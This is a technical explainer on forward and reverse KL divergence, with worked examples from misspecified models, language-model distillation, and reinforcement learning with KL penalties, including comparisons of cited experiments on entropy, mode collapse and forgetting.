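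Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that SafeBayes isn't a general solution either. For linear regression, the most useful lesson from SafeBayes may be to check whether the noise varies with the inputs before trusting a posterior over many models.

### When the best model by KL gives the wrong decision

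Even a learner that converges to θ* may do badly at the task it was meant for. Suppose the clinic wants enough beds for all its patients on at least 99% of days. Under the fitted Poisson with a mean of 5, it would need 11 beds. But with 11 beds the clinic would run short on 3.8% of days, and it needs 14 to meet its target.

A Poisson with a mean of 7 would give exactly 14 beds, although its forward KL is 0.32 nats higher than that of the Poisson with the correct mean. Minimizing forward KL selects the correct mean, but the number of beds needed depends on the upper tail, and a Poisson with that mean has too thin a tail for these counts.

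Point predictions raise the same issue. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) note that the best linear regression model by KL is also best for squared error but need not be best for absolute error. For the waiting times with a mean of 1, the forward projection onto Gaussians is centred at 1, and predicting 1 gives an average absolute error of 0.74. The median is 0.69, and predicting it instead lowers the average absolute error to 0.69.

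If the loss is known in advance, the learner can use a Gibbs posterior, which replaces each observation's log loss with the loss of interest. It weights each parameter by its prior probability times exp(−η × total loss), where η is the learning rate. Under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter with the lowest average loss. The learning rate needs careful choice because changing the loss's units without adjusting η changes how quickly the posterior concentrates.

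### When actions change the data

The target has been fixed so far, but a learner that acts on what it has learned can change the distribution of the data, and therefore the forward projection.

Suppose a shop charges a price a and sells 12 − 2a units on average. The owner believes average sales are θ − a, with θ unknown, so the model has the wrong slope. With Gaussian noise, the forward projection matches average sales at the current price, which gives θ = 12 − a. The owner then sets the price to θ/2, which maximises the expected revenue a(θ − a).

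Starting from a price of 3, the owner estimates θ = 9 and raises the price to 4.5. The new data give θ = 7.5 and a price of 3.75. With repeated updates, the price approaches 4 and the estimate approaches θ = 8. At that point, the model correctly predicts average sales of 4 units, so further data give no reason to change it. The shop earns 16 per period. It would earn 18 at a price of 3, but the owner expects that price to bring in only 15.

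Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo call such a fixed point a Berk-Nash equilibrium in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium: A Framework for Modeling Agents With Misspecified Models* (2016). Each agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, which put weight only on parameters that minimise the forward KL from the data that the actions generate. Under their conditions, behaviour can converge only to such an equilibrium, but it may not converge at all.

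A low forward KL on the data is therefore weak evidence that a model is good for choosing actions. In the shop example, the divergence is zero at the equilibrium price, even though the model is wrong about every other price. Trying several prices would reveal that the model's slope is wrong.

### What it takes to reach the reverse projection

To minimise reverse KL from data, a learner needs to evaluate log p at the outcomes its model produces, and a sample from the target doesn't supply these values. Using the observed frequencies as p fails even for the clinic, because the reverse KL is then infinite for every Poisson distribution, since each gives some probability to counts that don't appear in the data.

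The reverse projection is straightforward to calculate if the learner knows the target's formula, at least up to a constant factor. For the clinic's negative binomial counts, it is a Poisson with a mean of about 4.76. A learner that has only the counts and uses maximum likelihood converges to a Poisson with a mean of 5.

Without the formula, the learner can estimate the ratio of the two densities by training a classifier to tell target outcomes from model outcomes. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier assigns probability p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) to an outcome x having come from the target. The log-odds are then log(p(x)/q(x)), and their average over the model's outcomes is minus the reverse KL.

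Training alternates between fitting the classifier and, with the classifier held fixed, changing the model so that the model's outcomes get higher log-odds on average. If the classifier is exact, holding it fixed still gives the correct gradient of reverse KL at the current model, because the missing term, E_q[∇log q], is zero.

This is a form of adversarial training, but not all adversarial training minimises reverse KL. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). With a perfect classifier, training on its original objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint.

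The ratio can also be difficult to estimate. If the two samples barely overlap, a flexible classifier can separate them perfectly, and its log-odds then grow without limit. If the model has lost a mode, the log-odds can instead be nearly constant across its outcomes. For the one-hump fit N(3, 1) to the humps at ±3, the best classifier gives almost every model outcome a one in three chance of coming from the target. The log-odds therefore stay near −0.69, which correctly measures the reverse KL but gives the model almost no gradient towards the missing hump.

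## Training a small language model to imitate a large one

A language model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), usually because the small model takes less compute to run. The teacher is the target p and the student is the model q.

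The teacher can generate text and give next-token probabilities after any prefix. Every token normally has a positive probability under both models, so both KL divergences are finite. The student can therefore be trained with either direction of the KL.

### What happens to a neglected token

The gradients with respect to the student's logits are the same as in the example with three outcomes: qᵢ − pᵢ for forward KL and qᵢ(sᵢ − s̄) for reverse KL, where sᵢ = log(qᵢ/pᵢ) and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ under the student. Suppose the student gives one token far too little or far too much probability, and divides the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the teacher:

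| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected | 0.3 | 0.0001 | −0.300 | −0.0008 |
| Overrated | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 1.76 |

The forward KL gradient raises the neglected token's logit about 360 times as strongly as the reverse KL gradient does. As the student's probability for a token approaches zero, the forward gradient approaches −pᵢ, while the reverse gradient approaches zero. For the overrated token, the reverse gradient is almost six times as large as the forward one.

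A common shortcut makes neglected tokens even harder to recover under reverse KL. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes the shortcut, which samples one token from the student and adjusts that token's log-probability in proportion to log(p/q). This requires only one probability from the teacher instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is correct on average, but the student would sample the neglected token in the table only once in 10,000 draws.

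### Direction and text source are separate choices

Training also needs prefixes at which to compare the two models. These can come from the teacher's texts, the student's texts ("on-policy" training), or a fixed data set. People often confuse this choice with the direction of the KL, because the forward KL between distributions over whole texts uses prefixes from the teacher, while the reverse KL uses prefixes from the student.

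The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for a text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over texts from a distribution a gives

KL(a‖b) over texts = Σₜ E[KL(a‖b) for token t, given its prefix]

where the prefixes come from a, the distribution in the first slot.

For example, suppose every text starts with A or B. The teacher picks A 90% of the time, while the student picks each half the time. After A, the models agree exactly. After B, the teacher picks C 90% of the time and D 10%, and the student again picks each half the time. Wherever the models disagree, the forward KL is 0.368 nats and the reverse KL is 0.511. The second disagreement comes up in 10% of the teacher's texts and 50% of the student's, so the average totals per text are:

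| Direction at each token | Teacher's texts | Student's texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 0.405 | 0.552 |
| Reverse | 0.562 | 0.766 |

The forward KL between the two distributions over whole texts is 0.405 nats, and the reverse KL is 0.766 nats. The other two totals can also be used as training objectives, but neither is a KL divergence between distributions over whole texts.

In practice, minimising reverse KL over whole texts therefore requires sampling texts from the student. Reweighting the teacher's texts would work in principle, but when the texts are long, a few of them get almost all the importance weight.

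Even on-policy training usually doesn't follow the exact gradient of this divergence. In the example, the exact gradient would discourage the student from picking B partly because B leads to a second disagreement. Most implementations hold the sampled texts fixed when they compute the gradient, so they ignore this effect. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) explains that ignoring it biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy.

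A small forward KL on the student's texts can also be misleading. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports on-policy runs with Llama-3.1-8B teachers in which the forward KL became small after 10 to 20 steps, while the teacher's own entropy approached 12 nats, about the entropy of a uniform choice from the whole vocabulary. The student was generating near-random text, and neither model could predict how it would continue.

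### The early case for reverse KL

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that a small student model cannot reproduce every kind of response a large teacher gives. Minimizing forward KL would therefore lead the student to generate text that the teacher almost never would, while minimizing reverse KL would let it concentrate on getting the common responses right. They illustrated this by fitting a single Gaussian to a distribution with several peaks.

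Their method minimises reverse KL over whole texts, including the effect of each token on later ones. Without corrections, some students learned to repeat phrases or return empty responses. Such students can have a lower reverse KL than one that writes sensible responses. A student that always generates the same text y has a reverse KL of −log p(y), so if the teacher returns an empty response 0.1% of the time, a student that always does so has a reverse KL of 6.9 nats. A student that writes sensible 100-token responses, with an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token, has a reverse KL of 10 nats.

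Gu and colleagues dealt with this by sampling each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student and correcting the training signal for length. Their students had between 120 million and 7 billion parameters and outperformed standard distillation on five sets of instructions. But the standard methods used forward KL on fixed texts, while MiniLLM changed the direction of the KL, the source of the texts and several other parts of the training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change of direction.

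In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced generalised knowledge distillation, which lets the divergence and the share of student-generated training text be chosen separately. They distilled a T5 model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On summarisation, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did; the ratio was 1.9 on arithmetic and 1.7 on translation. The summarisation and arithmetic results used forward KL, so on-policy training can help a great deal without reverse KL.

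Agarwal and colleagues also varied the divergence alone while training students on-policy to summarise news articles. Moving from forward to reverse KL made the summaries less varied but often better. The difference in quality was smaller when sampling favoured likely tokens than when it used the student's unmodified probabilities. The best divergence depended on the task.

### Do the mode labels apply to language models?

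Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) objected in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that the single-Gaussian picture depends on the student having only one peak, while a student's next-token distribution can have any shape. They proved that, after any given prefix, the gradients for all the logits are zero only when the student's distribution equals the teacher's, for either direction of KL. In simulations, both directions matched the teacher after 200 to 250 passes of training.

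Early in training, forward KL first fitted the tokens that were likely under the teacher, while reverse KL first fitted the unlikely ones. This agrees with the gradients above, since reverse KL pushes down hardest on unlikely tokens to which the student assigns too much probability.

Wu and colleagues then varied direction alone on real models, using a fixed set of about 14,000 instructions and responses. They distilled GPT-2 from 1.5 billion to 120 million parameters, and LLaMA with 6.7 billion into TinyLLaMA with 1.1 billion. The scores below are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, on three test sets:

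| Divergence | GPT-2: Dolly | GPT-2: S-NI | GPT-2: UnNI | TinyLLaMA: Dolly | TinyLLaMA: S-NI | TinyLLaMA: UnNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 23.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| Reverse | 22.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Equal mix | 23.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive mix | 23.9 | 19.2 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 31.4 | 31.1 |

The adaptive mix gives forward KL more weight when most of the student's error is on the teacher's most likely tokens. It scored highest in all six columns. Reverse KL beat forward KL in five of them, by at most 1.7 points.

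Differences of about a point may not mean much in these results. For GPT-2 on UnNI, the equal mix of forward and reverse KL scored 20.4, but mixes with 25% and 75% forward KL scored 19.3 and 19.2, no better than either direction alone. The five random seeds used for each score affected only how the trained student generated its responses, so the reported ranges don't include variation between training runs.

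The proof also assumes that the logits after each prefix can take any values, but a real student uses the same weights for every prefix. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that students rarely have enough capacity or training for the two directions to reach the same result.

The earlier example of two forecasters shows why capacity matters. Suppose their distributions, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8), are the teacher's predictions after two equally common prefixes that the student cannot tell apart. The best student is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) under forward KL and (0, 1, 0) under reverse KL, as before. More training does not remove this difference, even though the student's distribution can have any shape.

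Zucchet and Linderman prove that, at any optimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining forward KL. Scaling all of an optimal student's logits zᵢ by a common factor slightly above or below 1 cannot reduce the forward KL, so the average of Σᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ must be zero. Each zᵢ equals log qᵢ plus a constant, which cancels because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The student's entropy, −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, therefore equals −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ on average, which is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. In the example, the student's entropy is 1.05 nats, the teacher's is 0.50 and the forward KL is 0.55.

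Reverse KL can make the student's entropy either lower or higher than the teacher's. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations, it usually lowered the entropy, but raised it when the student had too many prefixes to fit or the teacher was very uncertain. Both outcomes are possible in the example. The student (0, 1, 0) has zero entropy, but if the teacher's zeros become 0.01 and its 0.8s become 0.79, the best student under reverse KL has an entropy of 1.02 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.55.

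### Varying direction and text source separately

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, trained students with all four combinations of direction and text source. They distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, and computed both divergences over the full vocabulary, so the method of estimation was the same for both directions. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with the smaller teacher and three attempts per problem:

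| Tokens per training text | Text source | Direction | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Average response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | Teacher | Forward | 37.7% | 54.1% | 2,727 |
| 128 | Teacher | Reverse | 41.3% | 54.7% | 2,140 |
| 128 | Student | Forward | 34.3% | 55.6% | 3,876 |
| 128 | Student | Reverse | 42.7% | 55.3% | 2,482 |
| 4,096 | Teacher | Forward | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
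| 4,096 | Teacher | Reverse | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |
| 4,096 | Student | Forward | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| 4,096 | Student | Reverse | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

Across four benchmarks and both teachers, reverse KL raised average accuracy by 3.7 points with short training texts and by 1.2 points with long ones. It did not reliably raise the share of problems solved at least once, which depends more on variety between attempts. With long texts, it also brought the student's entropy close to zero, and responses often reached the 8,192-token limit.

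With long texts, training the small model on its own outputs (on-policy training) raised average accuracy by 3.6 points, about three times as much as reverse KL did, but it changed entropy and response length much less.

Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern for entropy when they distilled three Qwen3 teachers into the same small student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with either text source. On-policy training raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as switching from reverse to forward KL did. The low entropy of models from on-policy distillation therefore seems to come mainly from reverse KL, although they ran each setting only once.

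The loss of entropy matters if training continues. Zhao and colleagues used rewards for correct answers to further train students that had been distilled on their own long texts. The student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the one distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

### Adding a forward term

One remedy is to mix the two directions. In Zhao and colleagues' on-policy runs with long texts, a mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of reverse KL's accuracy and avoided the overlong responses. Equal mixtures and mixtures weighted towards reverse KL still produced overlong responses.

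In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) add forward KL only where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats, roughly 15% to 20% of tokens. They had found that 18.5% of the tokens generated by a Qwen3-8B teacher had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% for a student distilled with reverse KL alone.

They tested the change on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem:

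| Student parameters | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 billion | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |

About two thirds of the 5.1-point gain comes from three competitions with only 100 problems in total, where the student solved seven more problems. The gains on the three larger benchmarks were between 2.2 and 4.3 points.

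Rewarding the 1.7-billion-parameter student for higher entropy, instead of adding the forward term, kept entropy at a similar level but gave lower average accuracy on all four benchmarks in the comparison. The forward term also helps the student learn which alternatives the teacher assigns substantial probability.

Jin and colleagues also compared on-policy training using only forward KL with training using only reverse KL. Reverse KL gave higher average accuracy on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and lower accuracy on the fourth, by 0.8 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction, because the reverse runs estimated the divergence from single sampled tokens, while the forward runs used the teacher's distribution.

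A forward KL term may matter more in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information about how to solve the task. Any variety the student loses is also missing from the next teacher. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model this way on chemistry questions, varying only the divergence. Reverse KL made the entropy collapse, while a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL kept it stable.

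Other recent methods also use intermediate divergences, but they change so much else that their results don't isolate the effect of the divergence. In *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), a Pythia student with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 43.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 42.3% under ordinary forward-KL distillation, but it also learned to match the teacher's internal activations. *Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) concentrates the divergence on tokens where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident, and also trains the student on the teacher's ranking of its candidate tokens.

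Some problems with reverse KL can be remedied without switching to forward KL. Zhao and colleagues started on-policy training with short texts and lengthened them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 61.4% and cut the average response from 8,189 tokens to 1,049. In the same setting with fixed 4,096-token texts, forward and reverse KL had differed by only one point.

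## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Distillation needs a teacher model that already does the task well. Without one, developers can use reinforcement learning, which scores a language model's own responses with a reward and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one, or come from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

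If training maximises only the average reward, the best possible model gives nothing but the highest-scoring responses, even if there is just one of them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". The usual remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. For a given prompt, the objective is then

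E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y, ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty.

### The reward-tilted target

Maximising this objective is a reverse projection. Define the target as

p(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β(log p(y) − log ref(y) + log Z). If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with log ref cancel, leaving

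E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖ref) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p)

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the lowest KL(q‖p). Dividing the objective by β gives an ELBO, with the reference as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the training as approximate Bayesian inference.

The formula contains two KL divergences. The penalty, KL(q‖ref), starts at zero and rises as the model moves away from the reference. Training minimises the other, KL(q‖p), which measures how far the model still is from the target.

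The target is an exponential tilting of the reference, as in the I-projections onto constraints. The relative probability of two responses is

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = (ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

With β = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies their relative probability by exp(5), or about 148. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability and there are no others, the target gives them 99.3% and 0.7%. With β = 0.001, the same gap gives a factor of about 10⁴³.

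Two responses with the same reward have the same relative probability in the target as in the reference, whatever the value of β. So when the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, the target approaches the reference with its wrong responses removed as β approaches zero. This limit is the I-projection of the reference onto the distributions that contain only correct responses, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also show in *RL's Razor*.

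### A forward penalty has a different target

The direction of the penalty is a separate matter from the direction of the projection. Suppose we replace KL(q‖ref) with KL(ref‖q). The part of the objective that depends on the model is then

Σ q(y)r(y) + β Σ ref(y) log q(y)

To maximise it while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, we set the derivative for each q(y) equal to a constant λ. This gives r(y) + β ref(y)/q(y) = λ, or

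q(y) = β ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this target for cases where the reference can produce a response with the highest reward.

For the two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.02, the forward penalty's target gives 91% probability to the higher-reward response and 9% to the other. This is less concentrated than the reverse penalty's target because probability falls in proportion to 1/(λ − r) as reward decreases, instead of exponentially. Since λ is at most β above the highest reward, a response whose reward is g below the highest has at least β/(β + g) of its reference probability, which is one sixth in this example. The reverse penalty's lower bound is exp(−g/β), or 0.7%.

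Changing the penalty therefore doesn't amount to a forward projection onto the same target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the forward-penalty objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target, because the reward term still averages over the model's own responses. To minimise forward KL from the tilted target, one would have to draw samples from that target and fit the model to them by maximum likelihood:

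| Training method | Optimum if the model can represent it | What training minimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward with a reverse KL penalty | ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z | Reverse KL to this target |
| Reward with a forward KL penalty | β ref(y)/(λ − r(y)) | Neither KL to a fixed target |
| Maximum likelihood on samples from the tilted reference | ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z | Forward KL from this target |

A common approximation to the third method is to sample responses, keep those with high rewards and train on them.

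### Distributional control by two projections

In 2021, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues introduced generative distributional control, which chooses the target distribution by an I-projection and then fits the model to it by minimizing forward KL. The method can handle requirements on the overall distribution of a model's outputs, which a reward for individual responses does not express directly.

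For example, suppose a model writes short biographies, 10% of them about women, and its developers want 50%. The I-projection of the original model onto the distributions that meet this requirement multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by 5 and of every other biography by 5/9. Its divergence from the original model is 0.51 nats. For a strict rule, such as a ban on curse words, the I-projection filters out the forbidden texts, just as it filtered out the wrong responses above.

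Sampling text from the I-projection p is usually inefficient, so the second step fits a language model q to p by minimising KL(p‖q). Training uses importance sampling. If the samples come from the original model, a biography of a woman gets a weight of 5 and any other biography gets a weight of 5/9.

Korbak and colleagues report that this method performs comparably to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They attribute the success of both methods to matching a sensible target distribution rather than to maximising reward. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to approximate the right one.

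### How the KL estimator changes the objective

An exact penalty would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. For a token that the model has just generated, let ρ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model. Two common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators average to the true KL, because ρ averages to 1 under the model. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the KL usually doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

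The reason is that a change in the model affects both the estimate for each response and how often the response occurs. For an estimate K, the full gradient is

E_q[∇K] + E_q[K ∇log q]

Programs that add K to the loss and differentiate it compute only the first part. Programs that subtract K from the reward compute only the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, work out the effect of each choice when the responses come from the current model:

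- K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient of reverse KL, because the missing first part averages to zero.
- K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty.
- K3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL at each token, because averaging ρ∇log q over the model is the same as averaging ∇log q over the reference.
- K3 in the reward adds an unwanted term to the gradient of reverse KL. For a response of one token, this term is minus the gradient of forward KL.

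We can see the consequences with the neglected and overrated tokens from the distillation example, putting the reference in the teacher's place. A negative gradient raises the token's logit:

| Estimator | Neglected token (reference 0.3, model 0.0001) | Overrated token (reference 0.0001, model 0.3) | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in reward | −0.0008 | 1.76 | Stable |
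| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | 0.299 | 1.46 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | −0.300 | 0.300 | Stable |

With K3 in the reward, the "penalty" pushes a neglected token's probability even lower.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward gave better results. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The direction of the penalty may not be the only cause of these gains, because the same β can restrain the model by different amounts under the two estimators, and lowering β also improved accuracy.

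K3 in the loss is standard in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO's penalty is nominally reverse KL, but it acts as forward KL at each token. This makes it harder to attribute GRPO's behaviour to a reverse KL penalty.

Large systems often save time by training on responses from an older version of the model. In that case, none of the four choices gives the correct gradient. The two stable choices still helped in Shah and colleagues' tests of this setting, where training without a penalty was unstable.

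### The dispute over lost variety

Reinforcement learning often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Researchers have proposed several causes.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the target distribution. When β is low, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability, and responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Even perfect training can therefore produce a model with little variety. The value of β also determines which response the target favours. In one of their examples, a likely response has a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one has a reward of 1. Their log-probabilities under the reference model are −4.05 and −5.95, so the target gives them equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted,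 the trained model favoured the first response at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. It takes the good response z that is most likely under the reference and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β(log ref(z) − log ref(y))

The target then gives all good responses the same probability. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference, the rarer one needs a reward bonus of only 0.044 at β = 0.02 to become equally likely under the target.

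GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. With ordinary rewards, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often. Because MARA changes only the rewards, this is good evidence that the target matters. But the target cannot explain every collapse. Most of the collapsed runs collapsed onto 1, the likelier answer under the reference, which implies that some collapsed onto 2. With equal rewards, the target never gives 2 a higher probability than 1.

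The results on realistic tasks were more modest. In creative chat, MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with about 1.3 for two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, compared with 3.9 or 4.0 for the standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In two molecule-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules at the lower of two score thresholds.

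Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL's mode-seeking. They describe GRPO as minimising reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(r(y)/α), in the limit where α goes to zero. In that limit, however, the target puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so a forward projection would collapse too. Their derivation therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation at least as well as their own.

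Their method, DMPO, adds a second term to GRPO's loss. For each group of sampled responses, it computes a target proportional to exp(r(y)/α) and compares it with the model's relative preferences within the group, adjusted for response length. They tested it on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and measured the quality of each solution relative to one from a conventional solver:

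| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems with images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | 42.5% | 44.5% |

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of the KL's direction. DMPO's extra term is a squared difference, which is the same in both directions. The term is also computed only on responses the model already produces, so it cannot detect kinds of solution that the model never produces. Without GRPO's loss, the term scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO. The main measure also tracks solution quality rather than variety, and DMPO's models had lower entropy than GRPO's.

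Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself. They consider a model with a separate logit for each outcome, trained by gradient ascent in very small steps. The relative probability of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(qᵢ/qⱼ) = qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains more.

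For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers 30% and 20% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Any split between the correct answers is equally good, but solving the equation shows that the ratio of the first to the second rises from 1.5 to 4.8 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to 38 when it has fallen to 0.01%. The drift slows because the average reward approaches that of the correct answers.

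This result applies to an objective without a KL penalty. A reverse KL penalty in effect subtracts β log(q(y)/ref(y)) from the reward of each response y. At the tilted target, all responses have the same penalized reward, so the drift stops. If β is small, the ratio can first move well away from 1.5 and then return only slowly.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The distance from the reward-proportional distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003 on this grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 on a four-dimensional one. This measure favours the corrected method because only that method aims at the reward-proportional distribution.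 GRPO's preference for one of four equally good regions is clearer evidence of collapse.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a fourth proposal, DPH-RL, which replaces the reverse KL penalty with other f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. DPH-RL estimates these divergences using samples from the initial model. The paper reports better results on mathematics and database queries, for both single and repeated attempts, and less forgetting on other tasks. Changing the penalty also changes the target, as it did with the forward penalty, so this improvement does not establish that reverse projection was the problem.

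### Telling the explanations apart

On a task with few possible answers, researchers could calculate the tilted target exactly and test directly why a trained model's answers have little variety. If the model matches the target, the target is the cause. If the model is more concentrated than the target, they could then fit the same model to the same target by forward KL, using exact samples. An improvement would suggest that the direction of the projection caused the extra concentration.

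The target doesn't depend on the training time or the starting model, as long as the reference stays fixed. If changing either one affects which correct answer the model keeps, the cause must be the learning dynamics, not the target.

The experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of direction. Their target was the reference model with incorrect responses filtered out, and outputs became more diverse but less precise as the divergence moved towards forward KL. This suggests that direction matters for real language models. It doesn't conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, since no choice of direction can add variety that the target lacks.

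### Forgetting other abilities

Training on a new task can also damage abilities that the model already had. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which fits a model to example responses by maximum likelihood. The examples were correct responses from a larger model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the new task and on average across other tasks:

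| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: new task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
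| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The difference came more from training on the model's own current responses than from the KL penalty. Removing the penalty from GRPO had little effect, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on correct responses from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

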